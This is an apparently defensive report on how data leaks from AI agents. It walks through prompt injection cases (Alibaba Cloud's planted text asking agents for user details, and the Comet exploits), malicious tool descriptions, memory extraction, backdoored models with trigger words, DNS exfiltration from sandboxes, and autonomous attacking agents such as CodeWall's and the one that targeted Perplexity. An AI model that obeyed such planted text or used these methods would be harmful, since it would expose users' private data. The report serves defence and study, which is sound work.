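*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August 2026. Such tools would lower the skill an attacker needs, but their development doesn't show that anyone has lost data to them.

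Scans of websites can only reveal attempts. Proof of a theft would have to come from the logs of the agents that read the page or from the server that received the data. Few outsiders can see either, so the number of real thefts could be well above the number confirmed. But most planted text is of low quality, which suggests the real number may not be much higher.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

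In December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent found that many of his requests returned errors after about an hour of normal work. Some of the responses from Alibaba's service contained a long block of planted English text addressed to the agent, The Hacker News reported in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

The text contained a request for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the public IP address and the location of the project's code. The request also covered the agent's name and model, its task, its operating instructions and the tools it could use. None of this was needed to answer a query about cloud servers. In kill chain terms, most of the request was reconnaissance.

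The developer checked whether someone else had inserted the text. The connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and he found nothing on his computer that could have altered the traffic. A different program got the same response, but only when it identified itself exactly as the official tool. These checks suggest the text came from Alibaba Cloud's servers, but only one person made them, and another user could not reproduce the behaviour.

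Alibaba Cloud then acknowledged the responses, saying on 2 December that frequent calls from an agent had triggered a control against automated abuse and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop delivering such controls as prompts and to act only on conclusive evidence of misuse. The Hacker News notes that this doesn't fully explain the responses, because a single request also returned the text.

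Providers often want to know what kind of client is calling their service. A normal way to find out is to require the calling software to send certain fields and to document them, so that the user can see and refuse the request. Alibaba Cloud's text instead addressed the model, which had access to the user's files and might answer without asking the user. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

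Verifying a source's identity is also not always enough to make its instructions trustworthy. In this case, an agent that accepted instructions from any official tool with a valid certificate would have accepted these.

### Disclosure and missing vulnerability numbers

Researchers who find a flaw of this kind usually report it privately, give the vendor time to repair it and publish afterwards. Vendors may pay for the report through a bug bounty programme. Customers learned of EchoLeak when it was published in June 2025, about five months after the report and after the risk had passed.

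The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives publicly known flaws standard reference numbers. Large vendors can assign numbers for their own products, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. Vendors decide separately whether to pay a researcher and whether to assign a number, so a vendor may accept a report, pay for it and repair the flaw without any public record appearing.

There are several reasons for this. Customers have traditionally used a CVE number to identify which version of a program to replace, but they have nothing to replace when a vendor repairs a hosted service on its own servers. Hosted services can still receive CVE numbers, and the record for EchoLeak is tagged as covering an exclusively hosted service. A vendor may also treat a successful injection as undesirable model behaviour and train the model further. This lowers the success rate without producing a version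 free of the flaw, and CVE records aren't well suited to describing an attack that now succeeds one time in fifty. Under Microsoft's definition, an injection with no security impact isn't a vulnerability.

Vendors may also close a report that overlaps with an earlier one, as Anthropic did with Manifold's on Claude for Chrome.

CVE counts therefore understate how many injection flaws vendors have fixed. The missing records matter most to customers, because a company that never hears of a flaw in its assistant has no reason to check its logs from the weeks when the flaw was open. The vendor may delete its own logs before anyone asks for them.

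## How data leaves an agent, and how the routes are closed

If planted instructions make the support manager's agent read 4,000 orders, the customers are not harmed until a copy of the records leaves her session and reaches somewhere the attacker can read. Security engineers call this exfiltration. Defenders have an advantage at this step, because software can check a destination against a list without judging whether a sentence in an email is an instruction.

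| Route | What triggers it | Does a person have to click? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | The attacker asks in their own chat | No |
| An image in a reply | The victim's browser displays the reply | No |
| A link in a reply | The victim opens the link | Yes, unless the chat program fetches a preview |
| A message or shared document | The agent calls its email or document tool | Only if the software asks for approval |
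| A web request | The agent opens a page | Only if the software asks for approval |
| Arguments to a third party's tool | The agent chooses that tool for a task | Rarely, once someone has installed the tool |
| A name lookup | Code in the agent's sandbox looks up an internet name | No |

### Replies, images and links

The reply itself is enough for a dishonest customer. Someone who planted instructions in an email needs the victim's software to contact their server.

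An image in an agent's reply can make the user's browser send data to an outside server. The reply contains only the image's web address, and the browser requests the image from that address when it displays the reply. If the model has written a customer's name into the address, the request sends the name to whoever runs the server, even if no image comes back. EchoLeak used this route. A link to the same address sends nothing until someone opens it, although some chat programs fetch linked pages themselves to show a preview.

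A website can send browsers a content security policy, which lists the sources from which its pages may load images and other material. The browser enforces this list regardless of what the model writes. These policies normally don't cover links, so the software also has to remove outside links or show the user the full address. The shop could display replies as plain text and keep only links to its own site, since a customer asking about a parcel rarely needs anything else.

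### Messages and shared documents

An agent with an email tool can send data directly to an attacker. One that edits documents may only need to write the data somewhere the attacker can already open, such as a shared spreadsheet, a support ticket or a public comment thread. These edits look like ordinary work and involve no outside server.

Code can set the recipient of an email in advance, but documents are harder to control because the people with access can change. The software could check who has access before each write, but somebody might share the document more widely afterwards.

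### Web requests and the Comet audit

Comet is a browser from the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can read pages, search the browsing history and operate websites. In April 2025, Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test it before launch. Trail of Bits published the results in February 2026 in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*.

The auditors first mapped where data could flow. They treated the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing data, as one zone and Perplexity's servers, which host the assistant's sessions, as another. They found that the tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history connect the two. In each of their exploits, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the user's Gmail messages ended up on the attacker's server.

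| Step | Where the data starts | Where it goes | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's page | The model's input | The user's request for a summary |
| 2 | Gmail | The model's input | A page fetch in the user's signed-in browser |
| 3 | The model's input | The attacker's server | The address of another page, or text submitted to a site |

In four of the five exploits, the planted text sent the assistant to an address on the attacker's site, which redirected the browser to Gmail. A check on the address the model requested would have missed the redirect. If the assistant had summarised pages in a signed-out session, it would have received Gmail's login page instead of the user's mail.

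Small changes in wording could decide whether an attack worked. The assistant obeyed one version of a fake system warning but recognised a slightly different version as fraudulent. Perplexity's head of security said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

### Arguments passed to a third party's tool

A tool receives what the model writes into its arguments, so the outside vendor that provides the shop's help-article search sees the customer's conversation only if the agent puts it there.

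*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) sets out three conditions for stealing the conversation this way. The agent must choose the malicious tool, it must pass its context as arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. The paper's attack deals with the first two through the tool's name and description, which the agent reads before choosing. The description presents the context as information the tool needs to work properly, rather than ordering the agent to hand it over.

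Jia and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-3-8B, to write these descriptions. They simulated 800 users, each with a request, three rounds of earlier conversation and three to five honest tools. A description earned no reward if the test agent ignored the tool. If the agent chose it, the reward increased with how closely the arguments matched the user's context. To measure the match in their results, they used the score

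1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

where C is the true context, A is the text the agent passed, and the vertical bars mean length in tokens. Lev is the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If a request is 20 tokens long and the agent passes 18 of them unchanged, the score is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9.

They then tested the descriptions on 200 new simulated users. The scores below cover only cases where the agent chose the malicious tool.

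| Model behind the agent | Chosen when the target was the request | Score | Chosen when the target was the conversation history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, used in training | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.98 | 65% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 0.95 | 67% | 0.91 |

ToolHijacker, an earlier attack that Jia and colleagues adapted, got agents to choose the tool almost as often, at 85 per cent for requests. But it recovered less of the text, scoring 0.74 for requests and 0.54 for the history.

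They also tested the attack on a real product, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 tools to choose from. It chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 trials, and the score in those cases was 0.77. The lower rate may partly reflect the larger number of tools, since the attack also weakened in their other tests as they added non-malicious ones.

All these tests began with the malicious tool already installed, so they don't show how many users would install it. The malicious tool was usually the first and only one the agent called. In the shop, this meant it could get the manager's question and her earlier chat, but not the orders the agent hadn't looked up yet.

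None of the defences Jia and colleagues tested worked well. Four detectors examined 200 malicious descriptions and missed between 97 and 100 per cent of them, probably because the descriptions contain no obvious instruction. Two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained further to resist prompt injection, chose the malicious tool for 8 and 10 per cent of requests, against 43 per cent for the original. Jia and colleagues think this is mainly because the training made the models worse at using tools. That explanation is hard to judge, because the original model picked the correct honest tool only 18 per cent of the time, and the retrained ones 15 and 17 per cent. A third version kept more of its ability to use tools but gave almost no protection.

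The alternative of checking a tool call's arguments for private information would also flag many legitimate calls. For example, a travel tool can't book a flight without the traveller's name and dates.

### Private memory taken through tool calls

Separate memories for each user don't keep out a tool that the victim's own agent calls. SPORE (Gao et al., July 2026) exploits this.

Many agents search the user's long-term memory automatically whenever new text arrives, including a tool's response, so whoever runs the tool can influence what the search retrieves. In SPORE, the tool's first response tells the agent to call the tool again with the whole conversation as its argument. Later responses contain only text about some topic, and the agent retrieves memories related to that topic and includes them in its next call. Agent frameworks usually stop after 5 to 20 tool calls per request, so the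 tool's last response plants an instruction that restarts the process later.

SPORE delivers the instruction and the topics separately because the memory search compares whole texts. If the same instruction appeared in every response, it would pull each search towards the same records. Earlier extraction attacks, adapted to work through a tool, had this problem. The best recovered 30 per cent of a 200-record medical memory from an agent running GPT-5-mini, while SPORE recovered 80 per cent.

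| How the victim uses the agent | Share of records SPORE extracted |
|---|---|
| 200 requests that call the malicious tool | 80% |
| 20 such requests, each followed by unrelated questions in the same session | 47% |
| One such request, followed by unrelated questions in the same session | 14% |
| One such request, then 200 everyday questions in new sessions | 76.5% |

The last result depends on the agent saving the planted instruction in long-term memory, and on the user's later questions being similar enough to retrieve it. When the questions had little in common with the instruction, the figure fell to 42 per cent. On the commercial agent platforms Dify and Coze, SPORE extracted 29.5 to 67.5 per cent, depending on the platform and the pattern of use.

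A user might well have noticed that something was wrong during the attack, because the agent properly answered only 61.5 per cent of the requests in the 200-request test.

A rule in the system prompt against sending private data reduced the share of data extracted, from 80 per cent to 32.5 per cent. Using a second model to clean tool responses reduced it to 54 per cent. Gao and colleagues instead recommend that platforms sort memories by sensitivity and limit which ones each tool can receive, though they did not test this. They also point out that a malicious tool can use access tokens that name the user to identify whose memories it has collected.

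### What the tool's code does

A malicious tool installed on the user's computer may not need the model to pass it anything, because it runs with the agent's access to files and can read stored memory, documents and passwords directly. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, February 2026) lists 13 harmful behaviours of such tools, including sending data out and deleting records.

They had coding models write the tools, then ran each one in a test environment to confirm that it worked as intended. This produced 1,300 small malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. They also hid malicious code in 5,727 real tools from public directories. Safety training did not stop the coding models from writing such code, and with commercial models each working tool cost between one and four US cents.

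VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, missed nearly all of the malicious tools. Hu and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are inadequate, but their results for data theft are more encouraging. Cisco's scanner for agent tools missed 5 per cent of the small tools that sent their arguments to an attacker, and 14 per cent of the real tools with the same behaviour hidden inside. It raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of 1,147 benign code repositories. All six detectors combined caught somewhat more, but flagged about two-thirds of the benign repositories, which would make the combination useless in practice.

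Scanners need to read a tool's code, so they can't check a tool that runs on its supplier's server. The user sees only the tool's description and responses, and the supplier can change what the tool does at any time. SPORE assumes a tool of this kind.

### Models that leak on cue

An attacker can also supply the agent's model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) presents Back-Reveal, an attack in which the attacker publishes a specialised version of an open model for download. The attacker has trained it to respond to certain ordinary words from the model's field, such as the names of two livestreaming programs. When a question contains them, the model calls the tool that reads the user's stored details and puts those details, encoded, in the address of what looks like a search request.

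Zhang and Pei built backdoored versions of three open models, with 7 to about 20 billion parameters, for livestreamers, dementia carers and students. The backdoor activated on more than 94 per cent of questions that contained the trigger words, and on about 1 per cent or less of 5,000 ordinary questions. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1 per cent, so a user would have little reason to suspect them.

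The attacker's server can also answer the fake search with text that leads the model to ask for more personal details. Zhang and Pei tested two filters that examine retrieved text, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Plain instructions got past NeMo Guardrails 40 per cent of the time and LLM Guard 27 per cent, but answers that worked a hint into factual prose got past them 87 and 81 per cent of the time. Zhang and Pei also estimate that five turns with a cooperative user would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details, or 2.6 if the user had an even chance of staying engaged at each turn. They calculated these figures from other results and did not measure them in conversations.

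The filters could not have stopped the first theft, because they check incoming content and the data leaves in the outgoing request. Zhang and Pei suggest four other measures, which they did not test. Operators could restrict outgoing requests to approved servers, flag long unreadable strings in arguments, prevent a single run from both reading memory and contacting arbitrary servers, and check where a model came from. Flagging unreadable strings would not catch ContextLeak, whose arguments are ordinary sentences.

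### Name lookups from a code sandbox

Some agents write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Operators run this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that may have no internet access. Amazon once described the Sandbox mode of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building agents, as having "complete isolation with no external access".

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (March 2026) showed that this was not quite true. Programs look up a website's numerical address by sending its name to the Domain Name System (DNS). The owner of a domain controls the server that answers queries for every name in it. Code in the sandbox could therefore put data at the front of a name in the attacker's domain and look it up. The connection to the site failed, but the query had already reached the attacker's server, and the answers could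 carry commands back.

Each lookup carried up to 60 characters of encoded text, or 45 bytes. Sending 4,000 orders of 100 bytes each would take about 8,900 lookups, which a program could make quickly.

An attacker first has to get code to run in the sandbox. BeyondTrust did this with a spreadsheet containing planted instructions that could influence the code the model wrote. Another way would be to compromise one of the more than 270 software packages included in the sandbox. The possible damage depended on the permissions of the sandbox's service account. The default account in Amazon's starter kit could read all of the customer's files in S3, Amazon's storage service, and all the secrets stored in the customer's cloud account.

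BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and Amazon reproduced it within days. Amazon deployed a fix in November but withdrew it, then decided in December to change the documentation instead. Amazon said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It explained that sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach S3, and that customers who wanted full isolation could use VPC mode, which runs the code inside their own private network. BeyondTrust records that Amazon closed the route on 15 April 2026, after publication.

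In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) reports retesting the service on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, lookups of outside names now failed. In VPC mode they still succeeded, even though Gebala's private network had no connection to the internet, because Amazon's name service handled the lookups. A DNS firewall that allowed only Amazon's own names blocked them, so a customer who had moved to VPC mode for safety would still have needed one. Gebala tested one region and did not set up a server to receive data, so the test shows that the route was open but does not demonstrate a theft.

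### Why an allowed site can reopen the route

Lists of allowed destinations stop an agent from sending data to servers that only the attacker uses. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes how operators can apply such a list to AgentCore's browser and code tools with a network firewall. The firewall operates outside the model, so a planted instruction can't make the firewall allow an exception.

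A domain list controls which server receives the data, but an attacker may also have an account on that server. If the shop lets its agent post to a public code-hosting site, planted instructions can make it post customer records to the attacker's project. Sandbox mode has the same problem because it can still reach Amazon's storage service, S3, where an attacker can rent space. Gebala warns that code in the sandbox might copy data to the attacker's space if the service account has permission to write there, though he did not test this. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* also argues that Sandbox mode does not protect the account's credentials.

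AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode more cautiously, as providing limited external network access. An automatic AWS compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom code sandbox that uses the mode.

Redirects on allowed sites create another gap. If the software checks only the first address, an allowed page can forward the request, with any data in it, to a server that isn't on the list. Some allowed sites will also fetch other addresses on request, as a Microsoft service did in EchoLeak. The software has to check every address in a chain of redirects, and the list should name particular accounts and actions as well as domains. The shop's agent might need to read one project on the code-hosting site but never to post there.

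### Public addresses and proxies

An agent that researches topics on the open web can't be limited to a short list of sites. Its software can instead check each address against an independent search index, and refuse to open it or ask the user first if the index hasn't already recorded it. An address that contains a customer's phone number would almost certainly be missing from the index.

Some information can still get out, because the agent's choice of which page to visit can encode data. If the attacker has 1,024 pages in the index, each visit can convey 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so six visits would be enough. Limiting the number of requests per task slows this down, but won't protect a secret that short.

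Operators can enforce all these rules with a proxy, a server that every outgoing request must pass through. It can apply the list, follow redirects, limit the size of requests and keep a log that code in the sandbox can't alter. A proxy that forwards everything gives no protection, because the data is in the address it forwards. Even a proxy that enforces the rules can't detect whether an approved tool supplier is misusing the arguments it receives.

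### Approval before sending

The software can also ask the user for approval before sending any data out. This works best when the request shows the actual recipient and full content. A description written by the model is less reliable because planted instructions may have influenced it. The request also has to go to the right person, as BodySnatcher showed.

Asking the user for approval works well for actions that are rare and easy to judge. A manager who asked for a summary of complaints can easily refuse when the agent asks to email 4,000 orders to a stranger. Approval works less well for checking tool arguments, because an agent may make dozens of calls in one task and most contain some private detail for a good reason. If the software asked about every call, many users would soon approve them without reading.

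## Software flaws and stolen credentials around the agent

If a stranger finds an address on the shop's web server that returns the orders without a login, requiring the support manager's approval doesn't prevent the theft. Training the model doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't involve the model. Preventing this kind of theft depends on ordinary software security: which addresses require a login, how the software builds its database queries, where it stores its keys, and how many other companies have copies of those keys.

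### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an AI platform that the consultancy McKinsey built for its roughly 43,000 employees, who use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent run by CodeWall, a security start-up, attacked it. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and gained read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens.

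The agent first found the publicly accessible documentation for Lilli's programming interface. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints (addresses where other programs can call the service), 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved employees' searches to the database.

That endpoint had an SQL injection flaw in an unusual place, the field names. A request to it consisted of field names and values, such as a field called "email" containing Ana's address. Lilli's software correctly passed the values through parameterised queries but pasted the field names straight into the SQL command. Parameterised queries can't protect column names, which are part of the command itself, so a program that accepts them from outside has to check them against a fixed list. Lilli's error messages repeated the field names, which helped the agent work out how the query was built. After fifteen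 attempts it was receiving live data. Price says that McKinsey's own tests had missed the flaw for more than two years and that ZAP, a widely used scanner, missed it too.

CodeWall reports that the database held 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages of the documents that Lilli searches. The agent also read individual employees' search histories through a second flaw, which let it open records without a check on who owned them.

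It also found 95 configurations containing system prompts and model settings. Operators shouldn't count on keeping prompts secret, but an attacker could have rewritten these too, because they were in the same database. The new text would have reached the model as operator instructions in every employee's session, without a prompt injection. CodeWall says such a change would leave no trace in the logs. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, replies that this depends on whether the company logs database changes and keeps earlier versions of its prompts.

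CodeWall told McKinsey about its findings on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. CodeWall published the findings on 9 March. The company said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, had accessed client data or confidential client information.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* points out that CodeWall does not distinguish between the data its agent could have reached, the data it opened and the data it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples. A query can count the rows in a table without returning any of them, so the figure of 46.5 million messages may be a row count. The figure is also rather high for the platform's reported use. At 500,000 prompts a month with one reply each, Lilli, which launched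 in 2023, would need almost four years to accumulate that many messages. Heavier use than reported, or messages that the software generated itself, could explain the difference.

Accounts also differ on whether the files were exposed. CodeWall lists 728,000 files and says the database contained direct download addresses for them. A person close to McKinsey says in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* that the files were stored separately and "never at risk". CodeWall told the newspaper that its agent stopped trying to open files once it found the problems, so there is no public evidence that the addresses worked.

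The commentary also questions whether McKinsey's disclosure policy allowed anyone to test a production database. Price says it did, and that McKinsey's staff read and amended his post before agreeing on a publication date. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) says McKinsey's vulnerability programme had invited the attack. If McKinsey's staff did review the post, they had a chance to object to its numbers, which gives those numbers some support.

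Requiring a login on all 22 endpoints would have kept out everyone without a McKinsey account, even with the injection flaw in place. The login would have to verify the user's identity, since in BodySnatcher an email address was enough to pass for an employee. Storing the prompts separately, where the search endpoint's database login could not change them, would have protected them from the injection.

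### Link fetching and the attack on Perplexity

Many agents open links that users supply. The request then comes from the operator's server, which can often reach internal machines that the public can't. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker exploits this access by making the server send requests to internal addresses. A common target is the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine collects temporary credentials for its own service account. Suppose the shop's agent let customers submit a link to a photo of a damaged parcel. A customer could submit the metadata address instead and, if the software returned whatever it fetched, receive credentials for the shop's cloud account.

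On 2 December 2026 Perplexity disclosed that an AI agent had attacked its systems for two weeks. The attacker wanted credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's customers use AI models from several companies. At the attack's peak on 2 November, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, roughly 62 a second, to some 28,000 guessed addresses in Perplexity's programming interface. It also guessed the names of files in Perplexity's cloud storage that might hold keys. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, Amazon's audit logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours, and the agent opened no private file.

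The agent tested Perplexity's link-fetching features with internal addresses. When the software refused them, the agent tried other ways of writing the same addresses, and public pages that redirected to internal ones. It also tried DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the IP address behind a domain they control after the software checks it but before the software connects.

| Moment | Where the attacker's name points | Software that checks only beforehand | Software that checks on connecting |
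|---|---|---|---|
| The software receives the link | A harmless public address | Approves the name | Has not decided yet |
| The software opens the connection | An internal address | Connects, since it has approved the name | Refuses |

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, explains in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) that the company's software looks up a server's numerical address and checks it at the moment of connection. It connects to the same address it checked, so changing where the name points beforehand has no effect. Different spellings of an internal address all lead to the same number, and a redirect requires a new connection, which the software checks again. The check protects only internal machines, so the shop would still need a list of allowed destinations to stop an agent from sending data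 to an attacker's public server.

*Exposed by Design* describes an MCP server without such a check. The server processed documents, and one of its tools fetched any address it received. A request for the metadata address took 11.9 seconds, while a comparison request took 0.3 seconds, and the paper concludes that the server could reach the metadata service. The delay is fairly weak evidence for this, because a metadata service normally answers at once and a long wait could also mean that something had blocked the connection. The developer fixed the tool by limiting it to approved sites.

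### How Perplexity linked the accounts

Perplexity limits how many requests one account can make, so the attacker used more than 40 accounts registered to disposable email addresses and about 290 proxy addresses. No single account showed the whole attack. Perplexity Computer, the company's agent platform, detected the pattern in the application logs and alerted the security team. According to Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026), the platform grouped the accounts by shared internet addresses, email domains and callback servers. Operators could use the same method to detect someone copying a knowledge base through several accounts.

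The alert came on 2 November, the day of the largest burst. The attacker had created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and used them for a few test requests, so the early phase went unnoticed for at least five days. An attacker who had kept to that pace would have been harder to find, but the attempts would still have failed. Perplexity has since blocked the DNS services the attacker used and tightened its network and access controls.

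### Two other companies

Perplexity's team traced several of the tests to an outside server and scanned it on 4 November. It had 207 open ports, and 29 of them served public directories with more than 10,000 of the attacker's files. The files showed that the attacker used Cairn, an open-source tool that coordinates AI agents for security testing. The operator sets a goal, and Cairn records what the agents find and assigns them further tasks. In one campaign the agent created 276 tasks for itself in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at a time. Perplexity counted 37 lines of attack that the agent had marked as dead ends, but later tasks returned to 19 of them and tried something new.

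The files also described attacks on two companies that Perplexity has not named. At the first, the agent found a customer's access token in the history of a code repository, where it remained after being deleted from the current code. The token still worked, and the agent used it to take over the customer's workspace and obtain temporary Amazon credentials, but these did not include permission to use Bedrock. At the second, the agent logged in to an exposed management interface in a demonstration environment and installed a program that ran commands. The program collected passwords and other secrets for 15 hours, but the company's systems rejected its attempts to reach Bedrock. Perplexity warned both companies on 4 November, while the attacks were still in progress. According to NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026), the files don't show what the operator wanted the models for.

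Much of this account comes from the attacking agent's notes on its own work, and Perplexity cautions that agents can misread responses or exaggerate partial access. An agent may, for example, record a success when it has only found an error page. The installed program's contacts with the attacker's server, about 1,000 in total, are better evidence because they were logged. Some of CodeWall's claims about Lilli need the same caution, because an AI agent also carried out that attack and did much of the reporting.

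### Counting open tool servers

Three studies from 2026 measure how common open or faulty MCP servers are. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) looked for servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. *Exposed by Design* used eleven sources for its July search, then tested the servers it could. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang) started from published records of flaws and contacted no servers.

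| Study | What it counted | Main result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% offer tools with no authentication | Servers behind firewalls or missing from the two search engines |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 servers tested in July | 68 vulnerabilities confirmed by hand | Servers that rejected the first probes or had gone offline |
| He and colleagues | 24 published flaws in MCP software up to February | 21 rated critical or high | Flaws that nobody found or published |

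Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 servers that answered an MCP greeting correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the 7,973, 3,233 let anyone use their tools, 2,312 required a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in and grant a program limited access.

A server without authentication doesn't necessarily hold private data. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One was an internal customer database that a company had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The paper doesn't give the sample size, so the 40.55 per cent can't be turned into a number of leaking companies.

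*Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8 per cent of the servers tested lacked OAuth. In places the paper treats these servers as having no authentication, but the figure includes servers that require a fixed token or an API key. Only one of the study's runs counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23 per cent.

On the same two measures, Zhou and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of their servers lacked OAuth and 41 per cent had no authentication. More of the July study's servers lacked OAuth, but fewer had no authentication. This is probably partly because the July study computed its OAuth figure only for servers that had let the tests proceed, which leaves out some of the better protected ones. The two studies also took their lists of servers from different places. Together, they suggest that between a fifth and two-fifths of the servers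 an outsider can find will run a tool for anybody.

The 68 vulnerabilities include an SQL injection in a document-search tool, whose developer has released a patch. One researcher did all the testing and checking by hand, so nobody has yet confirmed the total independently. The study also found 687 tools that appeared, mainly from their names and descriptions, to let a caller run commands on the server. Some may run inside a sandbox, where they could do less harm.

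Of the 464 servers found on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later. Many were presumably experiments that developers had started and stopped. Attackers can still find servers that run only briefly. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports on a study by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which runs tens of thousands of decoy systems to observe attackers. In 2026 the median time before somebody contacted a new decoy was 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third.

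One AWS decoy imitated an MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. An attacker requested the list of tools and, 348 milliseconds after reading their descriptions, correctly used one to take the decoy credentials. Within ten seconds it was testing them. It carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes with no syntax errors, including a request for a Bedrock key. AWS believes with moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent, because a fixed script could not have used unfamiliar tools and a person would have needed hours to understand them. Tool descriptions written for legitimate agents evidently help an attacker's agent just as well.

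### Flaws behind the login

A server that requires a login can still be vulnerable, because the login itself may be faulty. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. When a user approves a program's access, the login service sends a one-time code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for an access token. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a program with any return address. An attacker could register a program whose return address was their own server and send a victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approved, the code would go to the attacker. On 72 servers the approval page did not show the return address, so even a careful user could not have noticed the problem.

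These 119 servers are a small part of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers excluded servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls, and those may well be safer. The attack also needs a victim who clicks and approves. The login service can block it by accepting only known return addresses and displaying the address before the user agrees.

The 24 flaws in MCP software that He and colleagues examined came from a search for "MCP" in the public vulnerability records. The search returned 119 entries, but most concerned unrelated things with the same initials, such as computer chips. In 18 of the 24 flaws, the software passed outside input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly. The share rated critical or high was 87.5 per cent, but this is weak evidence about MCP software in general because the sample is small and researchers are more likely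 to publish serious flaws.

Three of the critical flaws were in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a system that developers use to track changes in code. In one, the server passed tool arguments to Git commands without checking them, so a caller who controlled an argument could run other commands on the developer's computer. An attacker with access to the server could have supplied such an argument directly, or combined the flaw with an injection by planting text that caused the model to write one. Anthropic fixed the server in December 2025 by checking the arguments. The shop's order lookup needs the same check, even if the shop expects only its own agent to call it.

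Two other entries concern DNS rebinding against MCP servers on a user's own computer. An attacker could change the address behind a malicious web page's domain name so that the user's browser connected to the local server. Developers often assume that such a server is safe without a password because they think only local programs can reach it. The widely used TypeScript development kit for MCP now protects against this attack by default, though older projects are protected only after they update.

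### Tokens held by a supplier

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift read and write those companies' records in Salesforce, which stores sales and support data. Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

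The attackers did not need to deceive the chat agent, because their queries carried genuine tokens and Salesforce answered them. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's investigators, reports that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the exported data, which included support cases, for Amazon keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers sometimes include a password or key when they write to a support desk, so one stolen token can open other companies' systems too.

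Google at first believed that the attack affected only Drift's Salesforce connection, then found that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. They used these tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google was not a Drift customer, and its own systems were not breached. It advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen.

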